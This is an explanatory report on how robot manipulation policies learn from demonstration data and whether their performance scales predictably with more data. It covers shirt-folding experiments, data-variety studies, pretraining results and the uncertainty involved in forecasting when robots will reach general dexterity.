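# Robot Training Data and the Timing of General Dexterity

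## What does it mean for a robot to learn from data, and for that learning to scale?

A robot foundation model is a single neural network trained on recordings of many manual tasks. It can control a robot doing any of those tasks, or a new one after some further training. Such models are a recent approach to an old problem, getting robots to handle objects. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks, and factories have used industrial arms for about sixty years. Yet the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers or a suction cup, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Engineers program factory arms step by step, which works well when the same part arrives in the same place every time. A crumpled shirt lies differently each time, so rules for straightening one are very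 hard to write.

Researchers now record people doing the work and train a model on the recordings. Language models improved predictably as their training text grew. If robot models improve the same way with more data, the growth of that data can help estimate when robots will be able to do most human hand work. Forecasts of robot-driven industrial growth depend on that date.

### One shirt, from recording to training

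The basic unit of robot data is the demonstration, one recorded example of a task, with images and movements. *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes how staff at Hugging Face, an AI company, taught a pair of robot arms to fold T-shirts. An operator straps each wrist to a small 3D-printed "leader" arm, and the larger robot arms copy every motion. The operator starts the recording with a foot pedal. One camera films from between the arms and one from each gripper. Thirty times a second, the computer saves the three images and the positions of each arm's seven joints and gripper, sixteen numbers in all. The average demonstration lasted about 83 seconds, or roughly 2,500 snapshots. Over several weeks, the operators recorded 5,688 demonstrations, about 131 hours.

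Training starts from one moment in one recording, such as when the left gripper closes on a sleeve. The model receives the three images, the sixteen positions and a written instruction to fold the shirt. It outputs one second of movement, as thirty steps of sixteen numbers each. The training program measures the difference between this output and what the arms did in the recording, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, in the direction that would have reduced the difference. It then moves on to other moments. Hugging Face's first training runs made 200,000 adjustments, each on a batch of 256 moments, or three to four passes over the dataset.

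There are several good places to grip a sleeve when folding it, and a model that aimed for their average might close its gripper on nothing. Hugging Face's model avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them into one coherent sequence of movements, so it can produce one of the good grips instead of an average.

The result is a policy, the model that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Training a policy to predict the movements in demonstrations is called imitation learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the simplest form, behavior cloning, as a regression problem. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to write a formula for how good a fold is. The book also identifies the main weakness, covariate shift, which occurs when the robot encounters situations that differ from those in the policy's training data. For example, a slightly bad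 grip can leave the shirt in a position that no operator ever produced. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which makes further errors even more likely.

Hugging Face's best policy folded a flat shirt in ten of ten attempts, averaging 41 seconds, and a crumpled one in eight of ten, averaging 96 seconds. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate, the share of attempts it completes. At 90% confidence, eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 96%. Policies trained on the full dataset alone never folded a crumpled shirt. They succeeded only after further training on 1,200 demonstrations, some selected and some new, in which the operators kept to one technique. The value of an hour of data therefore varies, although scaling studies have to count every hour the same.

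### Why someone has to make the data

A language model can learn from existing text without a human operator, because a training program can hide the next word of any passage and check the model's prediction against it. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text exist. Nothing comparable exists for robots. Training a robot policy takes data "that couple observations with physical states and actions", according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu et al., 2026), a survey of the field's data sources. A cooking video on the internet contains observations, but it doesn't record joint angles, how hard the cook pressed, or commands that a robot could execute.

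People make the missing data in several ways. In teleoperation, a person steers a real robot through the task, as Hugging Face's operators did. The recorded actions fit the robot exactly, but every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, who often cannot feel what the robot touches. Handheld-gripper data, often called UMI data after the Universal Manipulation Interface, comes from people doing tasks with grippers fitted with sensors. They don't need a robot, so they can record in ordinary kitchens and workshops, but someone must later translate their motion into movements of a robot's joints.

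Egocentric video comes from a camera that a person wears at work, often with software tracking the hands. It captures human fingers doing real jobs, but researchers have to reconstruct the actions and fit them to a different body. They call the body that acts, whether arm, humanoid or person, the embodiment. Simulation generates robot movements inside a physics program at almost no cost per extra attempt, but the physics is approximate. Hugging Face rejected it for shirts because no simulator accurately reproduces how fabric crumples and slides. Finally, a robot can record its own attempts, including failures and recoveries, which human demonstrations mostly lack. These recordings depend on what the robot can already do, so a poor policy produces a lot of poor data.

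Ye and colleagues arrange the data sources in a pyramid, with real-robot data at the narrow top, then handheld grippers, human video and simulation, and general images and text from the web at the base. The lower layers are easier to enlarge but further from what a robot needs. This order is an overall judgment, with exceptions on particular properties. Most hopes for rapid growth in robot data depend on data from the lower layers being a good substitute for data from the upper ones. How many hours of one it takes to replace an hour of the other is an empirical question.

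### Pretraining, post-training and the vision-language-action model

Few developers now train a policy from scratch. Most start with a model that has already been through pretraining, which is broad training on a large mixed dataset. They then give it post-training, which is narrower and prepares the model for particular robots or tasks. Hugging Face downloaded models that the startup Physical Intelligence had already trained on many robots and tasks, then used its own 131 hours of shirt data for post-training.

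Those models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a robot foundation model built on a model of images and text, and it takes an instruction and outputs movements. Google introduced the type in July 2023 with RT-2. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Google's researchers took an existing model that could answer questions about pictures and trained it further on 130,000 teleoperated demonstrations, which had been collected with 13 robots over 17 months. Instead of words, the new model output short strings of numbers that specified the gripper's position, rotation and opening. After the robot moved a few inches, it sent back a new image, and the model output the next movement. When asked to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot carried it to a photograph of the singer. The model had learned how to move from the demonstrations, but she appeared in none of them,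 and it recognized her because of the web data used to train the original model.

That division of labor explains both the appeal and the limit of pretraining. A model can learn from web data which object is the strawberry, but the data helps much less with picking it up. RT-2 was clumsy. In one trial, its gripper lurched back and forth for several seconds before getting a strawberry into the bowl.

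Generalist, a robotics company, pretrained its April 2026 model, GEN-1, on recordings from devices that people wore while working, with no robot data. It then post-trained the model on about an hour of robot data per task. Post-training can also go beyond imitation by using reinforcement learning, in which the robot practices a task and the training program makes the actions that led to success more likely. Hugging Face judged that this would take too much robot time to teach folding from scratch, but found it promising for a model that was already pretrained.

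### What the exponent means

The claim that learning "scales" has a precise form, which comes from language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on datasets ranging from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and found that the error followed a power law:

L(D) = (Dc/D)^a

L is the prediction error on text that the model did not train on, and D is the amount of training data. Dc is a constant that sets the scale and has no deeper meaning. The scaling exponent, a, controls how quickly error falls as data grows, and for text it was about 0.095. The robot equivalent of L is action-prediction error, the gap between the movements a model predicts and those in recordings it did not train on.

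In a power law, multiplying the data by k always multiplies the error by k^(−a). Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/a) times as much data. Because a is in the denominator of that exponent, a small difference in a can greatly change how much data is needed. The values below are illustrations, not measurements of any robot.

| Exponent a | Error left after 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
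|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 50% | 10 times | about 2,200 times |
| 0.1 | 79% | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

If the exponent is 0.3, halving the error reached with the 131 hours of shirt folding would take about 1,300 hours of data in total, which a small company could record. If it is 0.1, the same improvement would take about 134,000 hours, or fifteen years of recording around the clock on one robot. Both cases count as "predictable improvement with data", so the phrase means little without the exponent.

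Even a well-measured exponent holds only under certain conditions. Kaplan and colleagues' law for data assumes a model large enough to use the data; with model size fixed, returns diminish. They also noted that the curve must eventually flatten. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accounts for this by adding a floor to the formula, a level of error that no amount of data removes. In robotics, one cause of a floor is that the same operator folds the same shirt differently on different days, and no model can predict which way they will fold it.

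A floor on the error increases the amount of data needed to reach a given target. If the error is 1.0 and the floor is 0.2, reaching 0.5 means shrinking the removable part from 0.8 to 0.3. At an exponent of 0.3, that takes about 26 times the data, compared with 10 times if there were no floor. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the removable part of the error falls along a straight line whose slope is minus the exponent. The textbook treats such a line as a local description, since different experimental conditions can give different slopes. Extending it far past the last measurement assumes that conditions will stay the same.

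For robots, we also need to know how prediction error relates to task success. Action-prediction error is an average over every moment of a recording, including the long stretches when the gripper is moving through empty air. Whether the shirt ends up folded may depend on half a second at the collar. Lower error should generally mean more folded shirts, but the formula doesn't specify how many more.

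### General dexterity, and why it arrives unevenly

Researchers have no agreed definition of dexterity. *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (Liconti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word through medicine, which separates fine finger work from gross movements of the hand and arm, and through robotics, where older definitions concern how freely a hand can move an object it holds. The paper's benchmark scores performance on set tasks, with 80% of the weight on completing the task correctly and 20% on speed relative to people. A hand that completes every task perfectly at a tenth of human speed would score 0.82, against 1.0 for a person. The paper gives completion more weight because simply finishing a task is still hard for robot hands. This weighting would greatly overrate slow machines if it were used to judge whether robots could replace human labor.

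In this report, general dexterity means that one system can do most of the hand work an ordinary adult can do, in unfamiliar places, at near-human speed and reliability. It has four parts: breadth (how many tasks, objects and places), reliability (how often the work succeeds), speed, and precision (how exactly the hand controls position and force).

Existing machines are very uneven on these four. A conventional factory arm is fast, precise and reliable, but has almost no breadth. GEN-1 reached 99% success on several tasks, folded 86 T-shirts in a row and assembled boxes in about 12 seconds, nearly three times faster than earlier models. Each of those results required about an hour of separate robot data, and Generalist writes that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra has roughly the opposite profile. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at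 robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes people using it to paint a picture with a cheap robot arm and to slice cucumbers, but it stops for seconds at a time between movements.

Shirt folding shows how easy it is to misjudge a task's difficulty. Ryu, Ahn and Cho (2026), in *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, sort manipulation into five kinds of difficulty, from finding a secure grip to sensing force, and hold that folding clothes involves all five. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson saying nearly the opposite, that folding suits present-day robots because it needs only simple pinching, no sense of touch, and precision of one to three centimeters (Holson's guess from watching videos). Hugging Face's result favors Holson on this point, since its robot had cameras and joint readings but no touch or force sensors. Folding demands a lot of perception but tolerates imprecise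 finger movements far better than seating an electrical connector does, though Ryu and colleagues rate the two tasks as equally demanding.

The four parts can improve separately because they have partly different causes. Breadth depends on the variety of the training data, while reliability at one job depends more on consistent demonstrations, practice and correction. Speed often depends on computing. The smallest RT-2 produced about five actions a second, when a robot would ideally get fifty, and later models closed much of that gap by generating a batch of movements at once. Precision depends heavily on hardware. If neither the robot nor its operator can feel a connector start to jam, the recordings contain no information about the force needed to seat it, and recording more hours on the same equipment will not add any.

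## Does a robot trained on one task improve predictably with more demonstrations?

The cleanest test of a scaling law keeps the task fixed and changes only the data. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ran this test with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on a real robot. They recorded people working with handheld grippers and trained a separate policy for each task. In Pour Water, the arm picks up a capped drink bottle, tips it over a mug and stands it on a red coaster. In Mouse Arrangement, it picks up a computer mouse and sets it on a mouse pad facing forward, sometimes nudging it straight first.

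### Thirty-two places and thirty-two objects

For each task, the researchers built three datasets. One had 32 objects in a single place, one had the same object in 32 places, and one had 32 places with a different object in each. They made 120 recordings per object or place. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or places, using all or a fraction of the recordings.

Each policy got 40 trials, all with objects or places absent from training. Testers ran the policies in shuffled order and gave up to three points per step, with scores scaled so that 1 means every step was flawless. The shortfall, 1 minus the score, fell roughly as a power law in all six cases.

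| What varied in training | Exponent, Pour Water | Exponent, Mouse Arrangement | Variety needed to halve the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.7 times |
| Places | 0.84 | 0.47 | 2.3 and 4.4 times |
| Both together | 0.58 | 0.68 | 3.3 and 2.8 times |

These exponents can't be compared directly with the much shallower 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found for text. Kaplan's law predicts the error on the next word from the number of words, while Lin's predicts a tester's score from the number of places or objects, and each new place added about 100 demonstrations. Each of Lin's lines was also fitted to only six points.

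Policies trained on demonstrations from 32 places, with a different object in each, succeeded in 85% of Pour Water trials and 92.5% of Mouse Arrangement trials in eight new places with new objects. The training used either all the recordings or 50 per place. Policies for two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials. Four people collected the data for those two tasks in one afternoon. Success varied by place. The Pour Water policy succeeded in all five trials in four of the new places but in only two of five in another.

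The policies began with a vision network that had already learned from a large collection of images, so not all of their ability came from the few thousand recordings. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on the robot data, the Pour Water score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether action-prediction error could replace robot trials. In Pour Water, policies with lower error tended to score higher. The correlation between error and score was −0.98 when both places and objects varied, and −0.73 when only objects varied. But in a comparison of two policies trained by different methods, the one with the lower error (0.0049 against 0.0060) had the worse score (0.72 against 0.90). High prediction error is therefore a useful warning sign, but prediction error is a poor way to choose between two decent policies.

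### Why variety beats repetition

More places usually mean more demonstrations, so the table above doesn't show which of the two helps. We can separate them using the raw scores in the appendix to *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. About 450 Mouse Arrangement demonstrations, spread over 4 places with a different mouse in each, gave a score of 0.39. The same number spread over 8 places gave 0.57, over 16 places 0.75, and over 32 places 0.85. Keeping the 32 places and recording eight times as many demonstrations raised the score only from 0.85 to 0.92. The contrast was smaller in Pour Water, where spreading the demonstrations over more places raised the score from 0.59 to 0.77, and recording eight times as many then raised it to 0.88.

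Repeating demonstrations in the same place helped at first, but scores stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per place. That was about 400 demonstrations with 8 places, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. In the largest collection, which had 16 places with four objects in each, the Pour Water score was 0.78 at 800 demonstrations and 0.73 at 6,400.

Survey statistics offers a rough explanation. Suppose a pollster estimates a national average by visiting M towns and interviewing K people in each. The expected squared error is then approximately

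B/M + W/(M × K)

where B measures how much towns differ from one another and W how much people within a town differ. More interviews per town shrink only the second term. Once that term is small, only new towns help. A policy tested in an unfamiliar kitchen is in a similar position, since a hundred recordings at one desk are still a sample of one desk. A neural network does more than take an average, so the formula is only a guide.

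In recordings from one desk, a lamp beside the mouse may indicate where to reach as well as the mouse does, and training doesn't penalize a policy for relying on the lamp. When the recordings come from different desks, only the mouse remains a dependable cue.

Other teams have found the same pattern. In *RoboPocket*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated Mouse Arrangement with a phone-based gripper, using 1,600 demonstrations across 64 pairs of places and objects, and again found power-law correlations of −0.96 and −0.88 with variety. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports that, in a simulated cup-stacking task, extra demonstrations in a fixed set of scenes soon stopped helping, but the policy kept improving as the number of scenes rose from 10 to 1,000 with the total held at 1,000 demonstrations. *EgoVerse* (2026) found a similar advantage for new scenes in human video, though it measured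 only prediction error.

The rule has limits, because variety helps mainly with whatever was varied. In simulations from *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), further training on many scenes with a single object raised success in new scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the method. Both methods made the policy worse on new objects, and only one recovered as the number of training scenes increased.

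Differences between demonstrators can even hurt a robot's performance. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced much of this effect to operators performing the same motion at different speeds. Correcting for speed improved performance by 15%, as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data would have. Hugging Face's operators kept to one way of folding a shirt for similar reasons.

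A robot can still improve after additional demonstrations stop helping. In *FetchMan* (2026), a simulated humanoid that had to walk to an object and pick it up improved from 40% to 67% success as demonstrations rose from 5,000 to 50,000, but was still at 67% with 150,000. The researchers attributed the plateau to the scripted demonstrator and used reinforcement learning to get past it. Fang and colleagues instead had people record corrections where the current policy was about to go wrong, and matched the performance of ordinary datasets up to twice the size. Both methods add situations that the original demonstrations lacked.

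### Does the curve have a floor?

Lin and colleagues fitted a power law in which the shortfall keeps shrinking toward zero. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) dispute that shape in *Choose What to Manipulate*. In their system, an object detector draws a box around the target in the camera image, and the policy learns to handle whatever is in the box. They trained 76 policies on 1 to 16 kinds of object for two tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching a drink. They then tested each policy on 16 new objects in a new place, with 30 trials per object.

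Wu and colleagues compared four curves for the shortfall. An exponential curve fitted best, explaining 99.4% of the variation for rubbish and 99.9% for drinks. A curve that levels off above zero explained 98.4% and 99.5% respectively, and a power law explained 94.4% and 99.2%. A logarithmic curve fitted well for rubbish but badly for drinks. They conclude that improvement saturates and that a power law wrongly implies unlimited growth.

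The second part of that conclusion is mistaken, because a power law for the shortfall never takes the score above 1. The shortfall might still level off before it reaches zero, but five object counts are too few to tell. The published statistics imply that the exponential and saturating curves each had three adjustable numbers, while the power law had two. Wu and colleagues ranked the curves partly by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra adjustable numbers. With five points, the standard correction for small samples makes that penalty much larger and would put the power law ahead of both other curves on both tasks. Lin and colleagues had considered adding a floor, but left it out because six points were too few to justify a third adjustable number.

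Wu's scoring rule may also create a minimum shortfall, because part of each score depends on speed and a policy that always succeeds but works slowly can never reach 1. The two studies agree well where they overlap. On logarithmic axes, Wu's exponents for object variety are 0.76 and 0.72, close to Lin's 0.70. The 95% interval for the 0.76 exponent runs from 0.53 to 0.99, so halving the shortfall could take between twice and almost four times as many kinds of object.

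The choice of curve hardly matters within the tested range. The table below compares two curves for Lin's Pour Water results on new objects, where N is the number of training objects. One is the published power law, 0.825 × N^(−0.703), and the other is an illustrative curve with a floor, 0.04 + 0.80 × N^(−0.85).

| Training objects | Measured shortfall | Power law | Curve with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
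| 1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 128 | not tested | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | not tested | 0.006 | 0.04 |

Both curves fit every measured point to within about 0.04, and 40 trials per policy are too few to reliably tell apart curves that close. But at 1,000 objects, the curve with a floor predicts a shortfall nearly seven times as large as the power law's. The power law reaches a score of 0.99 at around 530 objects, while the curve with a floor never reaches it.

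Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. Lin and colleagues predicted that Mouse Arrangement would need 1,191 pairs of places and objects to score 0.99 in new places with new objects. They had tested only up to 32 pairs, and left the prediction for others to check. For a single pair, their fitted law gives a score that falls short of perfect by 1.26, although the shortfall cannot exceed 1. A simple exponential with the same number of adjustable values fits the six measured scores more closely, and it reaches 0.99 at about 57 pairs. The same measurements therefore support estimates that differ twentyfold, or no finite estimate if the shortfall levels off before the score reaches 0.99. This makes it hard to forecast a date from a scaling curve.

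### Choosing which variation to record next

Short extrapolations are much safer and can be useful. "A new place" combines many changes, such as lighting, table height and clutter, and some of them may not affect the policy's performance. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) separately estimate the value of data for each kind of change in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*.

Suppose a team has some demonstrations with varied lighting, others with varied table height, and so on. To measure the value of the lighting data, the team removes all of it, then adds it back in steps, training and testing a new policy each time. Every test varies several conditions at once, so the curve shows the effect on overall performance. The team fits a power law to the results and extends it by the number of demonstrations it has the budget to collect. Four steps are often enough for a usable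 fit. The team repeats this for each kind of variation, or for pairs of them to save work, then collects more of the data with the largest predicted gain per demonstration.

In five simulated tasks, 100 extra demonstrations chosen this way brought average success to 66.9%. Splitting them equally gave 55.4%, and giving them all to the condition with the lowest success rate gave 58.5%. More demonstrations may do little for the worst condition, even though it is an obvious place to add them.

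On real robots, the advantage over the other strategies reached 26 percentage points, or roughly four more successes in about 15 trials per policy. In a task of putting a mouse in a drawer, a curve fitted to results from 0 to 60 demonstrations accurately predicted the results at 80 and 160. Zha and colleagues caution that predictions become less precise for larger numbers of demonstrations. Their real-robot tests also showed that a pretrained model from Physical Intelligence still struggled with changes in appearance, while demonstrations with more varied starting positions barely helped it.

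The method takes robot time, because someone has to test every policy along each curve. Zha and colleagues found a way to draw the curves without robot trials, by comparing how the policy's network represents images from the training data and from the new setting. This version chose almost as well.

### An average over 327 papers

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) was an early attempt to find a typical exponent for the whole field. Sartor and Thompson searched 327 papers on robot foundation models and on language models used in robotics. Only 26 varied the amount of data and reported success rates, though many did so for several tasks. The 131 fitted curves had a mean exponent of 0.276 and a median of 0.217. At the median, halving the failure rate takes about 24 times the data.

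Their mean exponent was 0.389 for tasks seen in training and 0.155 for unseen tasks. If these averages hold, halving failures would take about 6 times the data for seen tasks and almost 90 times for unseen ones. This gap is plausible, since most extra data resembles what a dataset already contains. But the averages come from only 15 curves for seen tasks and 27 for unseen ones, drawn from different experiments.

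The pooled exponent deserves little weight. It mixes simulated and real robots, easy and hard tasks, and models that output movements with models that only plan. In the median study, the largest dataset was just ten times the smallest. Sartor and Thompson accepted curves with as few as three points, and their formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit three points exactly even if the data don't follow a power law. They also kept only exponents between 0 and 1, which excluded 13% of the studies. Researchers are also probably more willing to publish a rising curve than a flat one. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), a comparison of policies on single simulated tasks, found that success often did not rise steadily with more demonstrations and sometimes fell.

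Sartor and Thompson compare their result with Lin's steeper exponents, but the two describe different kinds of growth. In Lin's experiments, every doubling of the data also doubled the number of places or objects. When the places stayed fixed, Lin and colleagues found no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. There may be no typical exponent for "more robot data", because the exponent depends so much on what the new data contains.

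### From one task to every task

One-task studies establish that a robot can reach basic competence at a short task with little human labor. Lin's four collectors recorded demonstrations of two tasks in an afternoon, or about one working day of labor per task. At that rate, recording 10,000 tasks would take around 40 person-years, which a well-funded company could pay for in one year.

That would produce 10,000 separate policies rather than general dexterity. Each would fail about one time in ten, and nothing would choose among them or handle a job that nobody had recorded. Lin and colleagues recommend 50 demonstrations per place only for tasks about as hard as theirs, and say more dexterous ones may need more. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that data requirements rise steeply as tolerances tighten, even in simulation. The estimate also leaves out learning on the job. As *Teach and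 Grow* (2026) points out, existing scaling laws mostly describe policies before deployment rather than a robot that keeps adding skills as it works.

The biggest unknown is how tasks affect one another. If learning to pour also teaches a robot much of what it needs to stack cups, a general robot might need far fewer than 10,000 separate data collections. If the tasks interfere, or share little beyond reaching and gripping, the reduction would be small. Lin and colleagues left this question out because they believed answering it would take data from thousands of tasks.

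## Do models pretrained on many tasks keep improving as the data grows?

If learning one task helps a robot with another, a model pretrained on many tasks should need less data for each new one, and the benefit should grow with the amount of pretraining. Researchers test this by pretraining copies of a model on different amounts of data, giving every copy the same post-training, and comparing the results. Several large studies since late 2025 have found that more data helps at every scale they tested. Their results differ much more on how much it helps, and the highest success rates come from models whose developers also changed things besides the amount of data.

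### From 200 to 4,000 hours

The smallest of these studies has the tightest controls. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a world-action model, a policy that also learns to predict what its cameras will see next. They used 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 hours of data from six robot datasets. Each subset had the same mix of tasks and included all the data from the smaller ones. Every model had the same design and received 32,000 training updates, so training on more data did not use more computing. The researchers then post-trained each model on five tasks, including sorting waste, folding clothes and plugging in a USB connector, and tested the robot with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or speeds.

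Average success rose from 8% to 37%, almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each doubling added about 7.5 percentage points. At that rate, the robot would reach 50% at around 10,000 hours and 100% at around a million, although the trend must eventually flatten because success cannot exceed 100%.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *HiFi-UMI*, pretrained a VLA on 4,000 hours of handheld-gripper data and measured its action-prediction error during training. Over one pass through the data, error on held-out recordings fell by 61%, following a power law with an exponent of 0.268. On ten tasks absent from the pretraining data, error fell by 41%, with an exponent of only 0.095. At these exponents, halving the part of the error that training can remove takes about 13 times as much training for the held-out recordings and about 1,500 times as much for the ten new tasks.

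Wei and colleagues point out that their exponents describe exposure to data rather than the size of a dataset. The exponents come from successive checkpoints of a single training run, and the later checkpoints had been trained on more recordings but had also received more updates. A model trained to completion on 1,000 hours might do better than this model did a quarter of the way through its training.

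Error on the ten new tasks also fell unevenly, fastest for handling utensils and tableware and more slowly for folding cloth. Placing objects on or in things made up more than a third of the pretraining data, while folding textiles made up less than 1%. An average exponent for "unseen tasks" thus depends heavily on how closely those tasks resemble the training data.

Wei and colleagues compared the pretrained model on a real robot with one that started from an ordinary image-and-text model. Both received 3,200 demonstrations of each of four tasks. The pretrained model succeeded in 69% of 160 attempts and the other in 51%. In the task of putting a remote control into a storage box, the pretrained model did better with 800 demonstrations than the other did with 3,200, so pretraining replaced at least three-quarters of the data for that task. The comparison covers only zero and 4,000 hours of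 pretraining data, so it can't show how the benefit grows between those amounts or beyond them.

The gains from adding task data also leveled off. With a different pretrained model, success at the remote-control task rose from 38% with 400 demonstrations to 85% with 3,200, then was 83% with 6,400. Each test had 40 attempts, so the last two figures differ by a single attempt.

### What a repeated recording is worth

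Training on a small dataset for as long as on a large one means repeating it. Zhao's 200-hour model went through its data about fifteen times, and the 3,000-hour model about once. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), researchers at the robotics company Astribot estimated the value of such repeats with a formula from language-model research:

L = B/D′^β + E

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

L is the prediction error, U is the amount of unique data and R is the number of times training repeats that data after the first pass. D′ is the amount of fresh data that would have the same effect. B sets the scale, β is the scaling exponent and E is the floor that the error approaches as data grows. R* controls how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* were 5, the first five repeats would have the same effect as about 3.2 fresh copies of the dataset, and further repeats could never raise that total above five.

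Astribot's researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same pick-and-place recordings, and the formula closely predicted its error on held-out recordings. The error was much higher on images with altered lighting and viewpoints, unless the researchers had altered the training images too. The fit covers only prediction error, not success rates. If the formula holds more widely, a company with a small dataset can improve its model somewhat by training longer, but the size of the dataset limits the gain.

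Repeating the same training data too many times can even make a model worse. When researchers at Xiaomi, the electronics company, trained models on their two smallest datasets, of about 2,500 and 5,000 hours, error on held-out recordings fell at first and then rose. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns details peculiar to its training data. The researchers stopped both runs early.

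### Up to 20,000 hours

Those runs were part of the scaling test in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). The finished model trained on more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data, but limited computing power kept the scaling test to between 2,500 and 20,000 hours. After pretraining, every version received the same post-training on data from robots and handheld grippers. The robots then put away shoes, packed bags, organized tables and tidied sofas. The post-training data included these four tasks, but the robots were tested in new places with new objects.

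| Pretraining data | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

Xiaomi (2026) wrote in its announcement of the model that the gains "show no signs of saturation". The gains from each doubling did shrink, as they also would under a power law. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of 0.3. At that exponent, the robots would succeed about 85% of the time after 100,000 hours of pretraining and 88% after 200,000. Three data points from four tasks are weak support for such a law, and the published comparison stops at 20,000 hours.

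In other tests, Xiaomi's researchers gave the full 100,000-hour model four new jobs, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine. It succeeded in 75% of attempts with 36 hours of task data in total, and in 85% with 144 hours. A model from Physical Intelligence succeeded in 40% and 53%, respectively, with the same task data. In simulated kitchens, after training on demonstrations from the simulator, Xiaomi's model completed 80% of simple tasks it had practiced, but only 32% of longer tasks it had not. The 32% was still more than twice the best earlier result.

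Teleoperated data shows the same upward trend. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) increased their pretraining data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, recorded on nine types of two-armed robot. The success rate was still rising at 20,000 hours. They then tested their model on 100 tabletop tasks, with 130 demonstrations per task on each type of robot. It succeeded in 17% of attempts on average, compared with 13% for Physical Intelligence's model and 7% and 4% for two others.

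The two projects got success rates of 75% and 17% from about the same number of pretraining hours. Xiaomi's robots attempted four tasks that were well represented in a large post-training dataset, while Wu, Lu and colleagues' robots attempted a hundred, with only a small set of demonstrations for each. Pretraining hours alone are therefore a poor guide to how often a robot will succeed. Performance that improves with more data can also start from a very low level.

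### How large the model has to be

Xiaomi's researchers also tested whether a larger model would make better use of the data. They trained models of about 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on the same 20,000 hours. Prediction error differed less among the three model sizes than among the datasets, and they concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

The success rates in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* support that conclusion less clearly. They rose from 61% to 75% to 79% as model size increased, or about nine percentage points per doubling. Increasing the data from 2,500 to 20,000 hours added about seven points per doubling. Success rate is the measure that matters to a user, and by that measure doubling the model size helped at least as much as doubling the data.

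A model can also be too small to benefit from more data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of recordings. The company tracked their prediction error on a long task absent from the training data. Models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving, while models with 1 billion stopped early in pretraining. Generalist calls this ossification, a term from language-model research for a network that has stopped learning from new data.

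Generalist also calls the change a "phase transition", which suggests a sudden threshold, but the model sizes it describes jump from 1 billion to 6 billion parameters, so the change could equally be gradual. Any threshold probably depends on the amount of data too, because Zhao's model had only 1.6 billion parameters and was still improving at 3,000 hours. A flattening curve may therefore mean that the model is too small, even when a larger model could still learn more from the data.

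### A law for error at 270,000 hours

The main result for GEN-0 is a formula for error after post-training. Generalist first pretrained models on different portions of its dataset, then post-trained each one on 16 sets of tasks at once, from building with Lego to packing fast food. The post-training data came from different people and places than the pretraining data, so the two datasets did not overlap. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on all 16 sets.

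Generalist fitted the same kind of power law that Kaplan and colleagues used for text, measuring the data in recorded sequences of movement. The company proposes using it to answer practical questions, such as how much less task data a customer could need after more pretraining. For a job that includes sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes, Generalist predicted the error after a billion recorded sequences. The formula's predicted error keeps falling toward zero as the data grows, so at some point it will be lower than any model can reach.

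Generalist also compared the models in blind tests on real robots. After post-training on 5.6 hours of task data, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. But even with the full pretraining dataset, more task data still helped. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from combining that dataset with all 550 or more hours of task data, about a hundred times as much.

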